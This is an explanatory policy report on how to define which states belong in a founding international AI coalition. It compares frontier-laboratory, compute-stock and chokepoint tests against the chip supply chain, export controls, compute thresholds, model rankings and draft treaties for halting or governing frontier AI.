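# Which states count as AI powers: drawing the membership of a founding coalition on AI

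## What a founding coalition on AI is and why its members must be defined

A founding coalition on AI is the limited group of states that would create, and be the first to join, an international agreement or agency on artificial intelligence. No worldwide agency yet has the power to inspect AI development, but governments have begun to ask for one. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to consider a new body that would set standards for the most capable AI models, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

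The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safeguard standards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, carried these tasks over to AI. Belfield's agency would write safety standards for training and releasing frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable level of the day. It would check compliance, at first simply by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, later by remote monitoring and perhaps by visits to data centres. It would also help states to share in the technology's benefits. The aim is to make frontier development safe and secure, and Belfield does not want to stop it. (Other proposals do want to stop it above some level, and an agency for that purpose might need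 different members.)

This list of tasks does not settle who should belong. By Belfield's count, the IAEA has 178 members, 92 percent of the UN's membership. An AI agency could likewise admit any state willing to sign, or it could begin with a few. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the body that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, describes these as two theories of what an international AI institution is for. In a club, like-minded states write rules among themselves and accept a smaller membership in exchange for cohesion. A universal body gives up some of that cohesion to include every state.

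The main argument for starting with a few states is that a small group can reach agreement more easily. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out that the more countries a mechanism includes, the less common ground they have. They recommend building coalitions outward from a core, in concentric circles, and think a single central agency would be premature. They also argue that no broad consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree. OpenAI took a similar approach in May 2026, when it backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The obvious drawback is that states left outside have no obligation to follow rules they didn't help write, and one of them may have something the coalition needs.

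So the founders must choose members well, and "the leading AI states" is too vague to identify them because it doesn't specify what those states lead in. The possible answers refer to different points in the physical production of AI, and the reader needs to know roughly how that production works to understand why they differ.

### From lithography machine to training run

Making an AI chip usually involves several countries. In the Netherlands, ASML builds the only machines on the market that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography). Factories in Taiwan use these machines to make the processor, usually to a design from an American company such as Nvidia. Taiwan dominates the fabrication of these processors, known as leading-edge logic (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The processor is of little use without fast memory beside it, and this high-bandwidth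 memory (HBM), built as stacks of memory chips, comes mainly from South Korea. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory stacks on one base so that they work as a unit, and this step also happens mostly in Taiwan.

The finished chip goes into a data centre, most probably in the United States. There, many thousands of chips are used together in a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The organisations that conduct the largest runs are overwhelmingly American and Chinese. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmaking requires at the start of the supply chain.

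No state controls the whole AI production chain. The United States has most of the chips but cannot yet make them without Taiwan, which in turn needs Dutch machines. Most steps in the chain also have very few manufacturers. Belfield finds that many have between one and three, whereas each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 worldwide. This concentration is the main reason to think a small coalition could achieve anything.

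Arguments about who holds what in AI often measure computing in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Training compute is the total number a training run uses. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Belfield reported in 2024 that regulators were converging on 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for giving a model extra scrutiny.

The other unit measures capacity, which is how fast a fleet of chips can perform such operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion of them per second at 8-bit precision, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform the operations used to train GPT-4. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

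Since chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had reached about 17.1 million by the end of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The conversion uses only arithmetic speed, so two fleets with the same figure can still differ in memory and in the networks that link their chips.

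Governments act on the supply chain mainly through export licences, which companies must obtain before shipping listed products abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and October 2023, using performance thresholds to define which chips the rules covered. Licences can also carry conditions. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that, under recent US policy, companies exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that the exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. China has also restricted exports of gallium, a material it supplies to the chain. It required licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

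But licences don't stop all smuggling. They depend on knowing where a chip goes after its sale, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the controls themselves provide no way to track this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

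### Three tests and the Dutch case

Each of the three candidate tests for membership attaches to a different part of this chain:

- Under the frontier-laboratory test, a state qualifies if it is home to a frontier developer, an organisation that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day.
- Under the compute-stock test, a state qualifies if the AI chips that it hosts, owns or controls amount to a large enough share of the world's total.
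- Under the chokepoint test, a state qualifies if it has jurisdiction over a production step that few suppliers can perform, that buyers cannot soon replace, and that its government can legally withhold.

All three tests need more precise wording before they could go in a treaty. "Hosts, owns or controls", for instance, leaves open which country counts, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, and the developer, the owner of the chips and the building that houses them may be in three different countries. But even in rough form the tests give different answers, most clearly for the Netherlands.

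The Netherlands easily passes the chokepoint test. ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography, newcomers to any layer of the chip industry would have to match decades of accumulated expertise, and the machines need a Dutch export licence. US export controls also apply to these machines, so the Netherlands may not fully control the chokepoint. It fails the frontier-laboratory test. Stanford HAI counted the notable AI models of 2025, a looser category than frontier models, and found 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Europe had two, one British and one French. The Netherlands had none, so it is very unlikely to be home to a frontier developer.

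The Netherlands also does poorly on compute stock and would qualify on this measure only if the threshold were very low. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined.

A coalition of states with frontier laboratories would leave out the Netherlands, the only state whose companies sell the machines needed to make all leading-edge chips. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the coalition is for. The omission matters little if the coalition exists to regulate developers, since the Netherlands has none of note, but it looks reckless if the coalition is meant to decide who may obtain advanced chips.

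### What the term "AI power" means

An AI power is a state that passes a stated test for membership of the founding coalition, so the term means little until the test is named. Everyday usage is looser. Stanciuc wrote that several of "the biggest AI powers" were missing from the September 2026 call, and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The Netherlands signed the call. None of the three tests alone would produce Stanciuc's list.

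An AI power is also not the same as a great power. Russia has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but none of the steps described above is concentrated there. The Netherlands has no nuclear arsenal or permanent seat, but at least one of those steps is concentrated there. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that control over bottlenecks in AI production may give states structural power that does not come directly from military superiority.

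A "middle power" is a state with some influence but below the top rank, a label Kerry and colleagues apply to India and Brazil. The label doesn't depend on what a state contributes to AI, so a middle power may pass one of the tests or none. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* stresses how much less money these countries have. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, a level that no coalition of middle powers could approach.

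Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is optimistic about "AI bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China that might build competitive frontier models if they pooled their chips and brought their researchers home. The plan describes how these countries could become AI powers under the frontier-laboratory test, but it does not show that they already are.

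Heavy use of AI does not qualify a state either. A country whose firms and schools rely on foreign models has a strong interest in the rules but very little control over anyone else's supply of AI, and its dependence may give others leverage over it.

A high place in a national AI ranking is also weak evidence, because rankings include many things that no coalition needs. According to Stanford HAI, Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and Germany has more data centres than China, 529 to 449. Stanford HAI warns that the data-centre count ignores size and computing capacity. Even the order of the top two countries can change with the counting method. Stanford HAI puts the United States well ahead of China in notable models for 2025. Akimitsu also used Epoch AI's data, but counted frontier models in a larger sample and found China ahead, 79 to 68.

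### Eligibility, invitation and votes

Passing a test only makes a state eligible. It still needs an invitation, and once inside it may have a large or small say. Arguments about "who should be in" often confuse eligibility, invitation and influence, although a different rule or decision settles each.

A state is eligible if it meets a written rule, but the governments that convene the coalition make a political decision about whom to invite, and they can pass over an eligible state. Taiwan, for example, has as good a claim as any candidate under the chokepoint test, yet most international organisations do not admit it as a state. Founders can also invite a state that passes no test if they want its money or want its region represented.

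*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, clearly separates membership from voting weight, which concerns decisions made after a state joins. The United States and China would lead a wider coalition of states, but at the start only those two would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Others "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development" might join the council later. Under this design, the Netherlands could be a party from the first day but have no seat on the council.

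The voting rule can matter more than the membership test. If states had votes in proportion to the computing power added on their territory since 2022, the United States would have 72% of the votes and win any simple majority alone, so admitting every other state would not change any result. If each state had one vote in a coalition of the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, any three members could outvote the other two, and the United States and China would both care a great deal about which state joined sixth. A government that presses for a strict membership test may be worried about losing votes, and a veto or a small council could address that worry without excluding anyone.

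## Who is needed depends on what the coalition is for

A sufficient group is a set of states that can achieve the coalition's purpose even if every other state stays out. A state is indispensable if every sufficient group includes it. Both terms depend on the purpose, so it makes no sense to call the Netherlands or China indispensable to "AI governance" in general.

Let W be the collection of all groups of states that are sufficient for a given purpose. A state is indispensable if it belongs to every group in W. As long as extra members never get in the way, we can test this by asking whether all the other states in the world could achieve the purpose together without it. If they couldn't, the state is indispensable.

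A state can be very useful without passing this check. For example, two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. If a coalition only needs memory for its own chips, it can buy from either country, so neither is indispensable. But it needs both countries if it wants to keep memory from outsiders, because either one could go on selling.

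### How small groups cooperate

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the basic theory in a 1973 article that began with ice hockey players who went without helmets. Each player wanted the small advantage of playing without one, though many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. Schelling asked how many people must give up such an advantage before they are better off than if nobody had, even though everyone else keeps it. He called this number k.

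Suppose there are ten states, and each one that cooperates gives up 3 units and provides 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten, including itself. Three participants would break even, and four would gain 1 unit each, so k is 4. The six states outside would gain 4 units each while contributing nothing, so every member would rather have another state take its place.

Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, applied this to states in 1985. He argued that a small "k-group" of states could pay for international cooperation, partly because its members can see how much depends on each of them. A popular theory at the time held that cooperation needed one dominant state to pay for it. In the example, a member that leaves the group of four hopes to collect 3 units for free. But the remaining three would then only break even and might well give up, in which case the state that left would get nothing.

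Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, turned the idea into advice in 2009. He wrote that negotiators should bring together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact on a particular problem. He put that number at about 20 for climate change and about a dozen for African poverty. Taken literally, the advice combines two conflicting goals, since more countries usually means more impact. Founders have to decide how much impact is enough before they can look for the smallest group.

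Schelling's k also treats all participants as equal, but for AI it matters a great deal which states take part. A hundred states without the United States and China could not stop frontier training, however willing they were. And k measures whether the members gain from cooperating, which they can do without achieving the coalition's purpose. A founding coalition must both achieve its purpose and benefit its members, because even a group capable of the first will fall apart if its members lose by taking part.

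### Halting frontier training

A halt fails if any developer able to continue does so. The coalition therefore has to include every state that hosts such a developer, or be able to stop the developer from outside that state.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance team, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP to prevent the creation of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By these estimates, the coalition needs both countries, but the two alone would be enough for only about two years.

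A longer halt also needs a way to deal with countries outside the coalition. MIRI relies mainly on chips for this, so it adds Taiwan and the Netherlands to the list of necessary participants. If China, the United States and their close allies all took part, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips it already had would wear out and become obsolete. This is a good reason to want the Netherlands in the coalition, but it doesn't have to join on the first day, because an outsider that bought Dutch machines would still need years to build a factory, learn to run it and find memory chips.

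The draft agreement gives these other states very little say. Every decision of its two-member Executive Council needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, and either can veto the technical body that runs the agreement. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, wherever they take place, need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees to them, while other parties may only recommend changes. The draft leaves any further Council seats to negotiation and sets no measure of the "specific leverage" that could earn one. An appendix sketches how this might begin. The American and Chinese heads of state would issue a joint declaration, the two countries would later make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, and other countries would join gradually.

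*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* gives middle powers a slim chance of competing in a race to superintelligence, and finds that they are largely unable to make a superpower stop by acting alone. The same researchers then designed an agreement that middle powers could start together without either superpower. It would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, the penalties would rise in agreed steps to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence.

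The designers chose 20 percent because it is enough to put real pressure on a superpower but requires few enough states to be achievable. This threshold is only a trigger, and a coalition that has just passed it is not a sufficient group, because American and Chinese developers could keep training until their governments gave in. Neither threshold measures anything about AI. India, the United Kingdom and the European Union without the Netherlands would pass both, despite having neither EUV lithography nor Taiwan's factories. Critics have pointed out that Washington could press members to leave one at a time. The designers accept this weakness and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving.

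If the middle-power plan works, each superpower eventually joins for fear of being the last one outside. So under both proposals, a halt cannot succeed without the United States and China. The proposals differ on whether those two join first or last, which depends on how willing their governments are. MIRI's draft is meant for when both governments have become alarmed about superintelligence, and it concedes that neither was alarmed enough in 2025. The middle-power agreement is meant for the case where they remain insufficiently alarmed.

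### Setting common safety standards

Partial success is worth a lot more with testing standards than with a halt. If half of all frontier developers test their models properly, those models are safer even if the rest don't. No clear threshold marks when the group is large enough, so the founders have to say how much coverage they want. They again need both the United States and China if they want every frontier developer in the world to follow the standards, but they can do without China if covering the United States and allied countries is enough.

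Belfield sees a case for the wider version, because having all the main frontier states in one forum would give developers less opportunity to undercut one another on safety. But Belfield expects three obstacles: general hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to the chip export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. Belfield therefore thinks an agency of the United States and its allies, without China, is more likely, and that it could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The members listed are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office.

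Most of these countries host no frontier developer, so an agency that only had to bind developers could do without them. They bring staff who can test models and governments that will accept one another's results. That is a good reason to invite them, but it rests on which institutions already exist rather than on what the coalition is for.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states without international safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that the AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country that was refused new ones could not rely on a stockpile for long, and its developers would fall behind. Belfield thinks five founders would be enough because the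 companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

To deny chips to outsiders, a group must include every supplier of at least one production step that the outsiders can't do without. If all those suppliers are in one state, that state can do this alone. Taiwan, with its near-monopoly on processors, could cut off an outsider quickly. The Netherlands could also do it, but slowly, because factories that already have Dutch machines would keep producing. If each is sufficient alone, neither is indispensable, because the other could cut off outsiders without it.

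Any real coalition wants to keep receiving chips as well as deny them to others. To supply itself, it needs at least one supplier at every step of production, so a country that is the only supplier at some step is indispensable. The Netherlands and Taiwan both qualify as long as nobody else can do what their companies do. South Korea is not quite indispensable, because Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, but a coalition without South Korea would have far less of that memory and could not stop the South Koreans from selling it to outsiders.

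Belfield does not go through the five states one by one in this way. The concentration of supply is good evidence that the five together are sufficient, but weaker evidence that each is indispensable. The agreement would restrict what large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can buy, but it would work without their consent.

### Building a joint frontier model

A joint project needs enough chips, money, researchers and electricity, but it doesn't have to stop anyone. It can buy some of what it needs from countries that never join. American and Chinese companies already build models at or near the frontier separately, so there are at least two sufficient groups with no member in common. No state is therefore indispensable as a member, and the founders can choose their partners.

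Belfield would choose American allies for a public-private partnership led by the United States: the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The Netherlands and the East Asian allies have the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long-standing intelligence ties with Washington, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful energy. The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which placed partner countries in three tiers according to what they contributed.

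The Oxford Martin School's blueprint excludes the United States because it defines "AI bridge powers" as countries that lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. It names no founding members and allows several levels of participation, from founder to research partner. Members could pay proportional contributions, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and receive access in proportion to what they pay.

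The difficulty is scale. Using Epoch AI's data on known computing clusters, the Oxford Martin School found that in October 2025 the other six members of the G7 together had about 7 percent as much AI computing power as the United States. The blueprint estimates that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the cluster needed for it will cost about $20.6 billion. It suggests that better methods might make up for part of the gap, and notes that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers work in or come from countries other than the United States and China.

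The blueprint acknowledges in its notes that any route to frontier AI needs computing power, which in practice means American processors. The project is designed to reduce dependence on the United States, but it would need American companies to keep selling to it and the American government to let them. It could do without the United States as a member but not as a supplier, so the United States could probably stop the project from outside the coalition.

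Others doubt that middle powers should try. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, thinks they would struggle greatly to catch up with the United States and would prefer that they build factories, robots and semiconductors. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and sharing sovereignty with other countries. The blueprint is an ambitious form of sharing sovereignty. A country that specialised instead might become indispensable to a chip agreement without having a frontier model. Belfield also considers a project by America's allies alone, but calls it very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

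### Does the purpose fix the membership?

The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Founders can state the coalition's purpose as an outcome, for example that nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Whether this outcome comes about depends on who controls certain things, such as developers, chips and the machines that make chips.
3. It is a matter of fact which states control them.
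4. Founders should admit enough states to bring about the outcome and no more, because each extra member makes agreement harder.
5. So once the founders have chosen a purpose, the facts determine who the members are.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Extra members can share costs, and MIRI points out that monitoring outsiders is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to watch them. Extra members can also make a coalition more legitimate, which is why Belfield ranks an allied frontier project above an American one.

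Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Several different groups may each be just large enough, as with the suppliers of memory, and then the facts don't determine which one the founders should choose. The premises support only the weaker claim that the purpose and the facts together determine which states the founders can't leave out. The founders have to choose the remaining members on political grounds.

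A coalition's aim and its limits on computing leave open who governs it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares the aim of MIRI's agreement and its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Both drafts would make governments monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. But the treaty would have a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region, and most decisions would need only a majority. A conference with one vote for each party would sit above the council. Russia would have a guaranteed council seat, while the Netherlands, which matters far more to the supply of chips, would have to win an election.

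A sceptic might object that people first decide whom they want to work with and then find a purpose that fits. Some evidence supports this. The Oxford blueprint's purpose is a frontier model that doesn't depend on the United States or China, which settles the most important question about membership before anyone has looked at the facts. China isn't a founder of any of Belfield's three international institutions, although it would obviously be useful to one of them, the standards agency.

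But Belfield's paper is also the best evidence on the other side, since it draws different lists for different purposes from the same facts. Britain and Canada are absent from the chip agreement, because they make none of the things it controls, but they appear in the joint project, which needs researchers. The lists would hardly differ in this way if they only recorded whom Washington likes. Nor is it dishonest to choose a modest purpose because the states needed for it are willing. Founders should state the outcome before they draw up the list, and then explain, for each important state left out, how the outcome could still come about without it. An agency for allied countries passes this check if it promises safe models from allied developers, but not if it promises safe frontier AI everywhere.

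A more serious problem for the argument is that the facts premise 3 refers to change over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could reach the same level with a ninth of the computing. More states would then be able to break a halt without buying more chips, and a group that was sufficient when it signed would no longer be. This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods, although its drafters call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

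Chokepoints may also weaken, though nobody knows how fast. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, away from a supply chain that didn't need foreign suppliers. More pessimistic analysts expect the superpowers to need only a few years to build their own supply chains. If they are right, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme but not prevent it.

MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, but a halt by the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years. MIRI acknowledges that the interval may have to be shorter. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the training limit for 30 days, but that would not stop a developer in a country that never joined.

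Cheaper training is less of a threat to a joint frontier project. It would let more groups build a model of today's standard, including groups that can't afford one now, but it might not bring them any closer to the frontier, since the leading developers would be using the same improvements on far more chips.

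## Having frontier laboratories as the test

A state passes the frontier-laboratory test if it is home to a frontier developer, meaning one "at or near the most capable level of the day". That definition is too loose for a treaty. Drafters could replace it with a fixed amount of training compute, a maximum lag behind the best model, or a place near the top of a ranking, and each version admits different states. They would also need to define "home".

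### A fixed line in FLOP

Legislators have mostly set thresholds at fixed amounts of training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Compute thresholds are appealing because a company can calculate its compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows how capable a model will be until it exists.

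Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models above the European line of 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Sorted by the developer's headquarters, 26 were American, four Chinese, two French and one Saudi. The Chinese models came from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, the French ones from Mistral, and the Saudi one from the oil company Aramco. A coalition defined by this line would therefore have had four members, including Saudi Arabia but not the United Kingdom. The Californian line of 10²⁶ FLOP was much stricter. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to pass it was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. The only other model on the list with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP was also American, so a coalition defined by the Californian line would have included only the United States.

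The United States accounts for about 90 percent of the estimated training compute on the list, China for 7 percent, France for just under 3 percent and Saudi Arabia for about 1 percent. Eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no estimate, so the true American share is probably higher. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg did a similar calculation with Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and a wider set of models. Poleg also had to leave out models without an estimate, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total.

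These figures are rough because the leading developers have stopped publishing them. Where it can, Epoch AI works out training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Otherwise it infers the compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for Mistral's stronger entry, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, were too high by that much, the model would fall below the European line. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that may be above it. A treaty couldn't rely on outsiders' estimates, so developers would have to declare their compute and let someone check it.

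A bigger problem is that even exact compute figures would be a poor guide to capability across developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a month before Grok-3. The two have almost the same score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, but Grok-3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train. (R1 has a slight advantage in this comparison because it reasons at length before it answers, which the tested version of Grok-3 did not do.) R1 falls below both legal thresholds. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it came out, but it also falls below the Californian threshold if a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right.

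### Why a fixed line lets in more states each year

Suppose the largest training run in the world used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly the estimate for Grok-3, and the largest run in every country grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, the trend Epoch AI projects for the largest runs. State A is home to the leading developer. The largest runs in states B, C and D are an eighth, a fiftieth and a two-hundredth as big. The table gives each state's largest run in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a state passes the Californian line once its figure reaches 1.

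| State | Size relative to A | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 4.6 | 21 | 97 | 448 |
| B | 1/8 | 0.58 | 2.6 | 12 | 56 |
| C | 1/50 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| D | 1/200 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 2.2 |

The fixed line admits one state in 2025, two in 2026, three in 2027 and all four in 2028, although none of them has gained on the leader. State D qualifies with a run that is still half a percent the size of A's. A relative line, such as a tenth of the largest run, would admit only A and B every year.

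Most of the growth in the table comes from rising budgets, but a state can also qualify without spending more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a budget that bought 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would buy just over 10²⁶ in 2028.

Epoch AI's projections for real models follow the same pattern. It expected the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to rise from one in February 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a range from 61 to 528 depending on investment. The same few American and Chinese companies would probably train most of them, but a single model is enough to qualify a state. A growing list mainly means more work for a regulator, but it would slowly turn a founding coalition of two or three states into a general assembly.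 That may be welcome, but the founders should choose it deliberately.

### A maximum lag behind the best model

A lag rule would admit a state if its best model is no more than a set number of months behind the best in the world. Whether China qualifies depends on that number. In Epoch AI's index, with data up to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. China would have been excluded for that whole period under a three-month rule and included under a 14-month one. Under a six-month rule, it would have qualified after some releases and lost its place before the next.

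A longer window may admit France as well as China. Mistral's Medium 3, from May 2025, scored about 135 on the same index, a level that an OpenAI model had passed in September 2024. That puts France eight months behind, about as far as China. But the score is uncertain, and at the low end of its range the lag would be more than two years. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites Mistral as a company that came close to the leading models while spending less. That may be right, but the index supports it only weakly.

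The lag is also hard to measure at any one moment. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a lag of up to nine months. A state's membership should not depend on which of these estimates the coalition uses.

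The length of a lag in months depends on how it is calculated from scores. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8 points is worth about seven months. But when Epoch AI compared the best downloadable models with the best closed ones in the first months of 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and a lag of only four months, probably because the frontier was moving faster by then. A treaty would have to specify the method as well as the number of months.

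### A place among the top models

A rule admitting only states with a model in the top ten of a ranking would have left China out in early December 2026, although such a rule looks simpler because anyone can check the ranking. The index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47 points. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports these scores.

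In October this membership test would have let China in. The same Kimi model ranked fourth until Artificial Analysis revised its tests at the end of that month, adding harder tasks in science and software engineering and keeping more of the questions secret. The gap between the best model and Kimi, the best downloadable one, grew from 3 points to 12, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026). Keeping questions secret improves the tests, because developers can't train their models for them. But it also means that a private company's choice of questions could have expelled a founding member.

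How far China trails depends on the test. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best Chinese model came 22nd in late November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). It trailed Google's leading model by 39 rating points, which means voters would prefer Google's answer only about 56 percent of the time. The gap in hacking ability was far larger. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to build attacks from 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A coalition worried about cyberattacks could reasonably judge states by such tests alone.

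One problem is that these rankings list models, and the American companies each fill several places. Google, for example, had the top three on Arena. If the coalition instead ranked states by their best model and admitted the top two, it would consist of the United States and China under nearly any test. That rule is stable only because the founders have chosen the number of members in advance.

### Who comes third

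The evidence is thin for countries below the United States and China. South Korea came a distant third in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, and Canada and Hong Kong had one each, like France and Britain. But the count uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, and a model can qualify through citations or historical importance as well as performance. The University of Illinois has three models on the list, as many as Meta. The count also credits a model to every country where one of its authors has an institution, so some models count twice. The figures are therefore weak evidence of who could train a frontier model, though they are good evidence of where AI research gets noticed.

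Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, lists France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as notable contributors behind the two leaders. The United Kingdom and Canada are also candidates. All five claims are disputed, for different reasons. The United Kingdom has a frontier laboratory, but it may not count as British. South Korea's laboratories are clearly Korean but have not reached the frontier.

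### Whose laboratory is it?

A laboratory's nationality could depend on where it has its headquarters, who owns it, where it trains its models, or which government has legal power over the training. All four point to the United States for OpenAI, but not all four do for Google DeepMind.

DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Google has owned it since 2014. Epoch AI's index lists its models under both Britain and the United States. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, so by this measure Britain was home to one of the best models in the world. Britain looks much weaker in Stanford HAI's count by country. Stanford HAI's separate count by company includes DeepMind's models in Google's total of 12.

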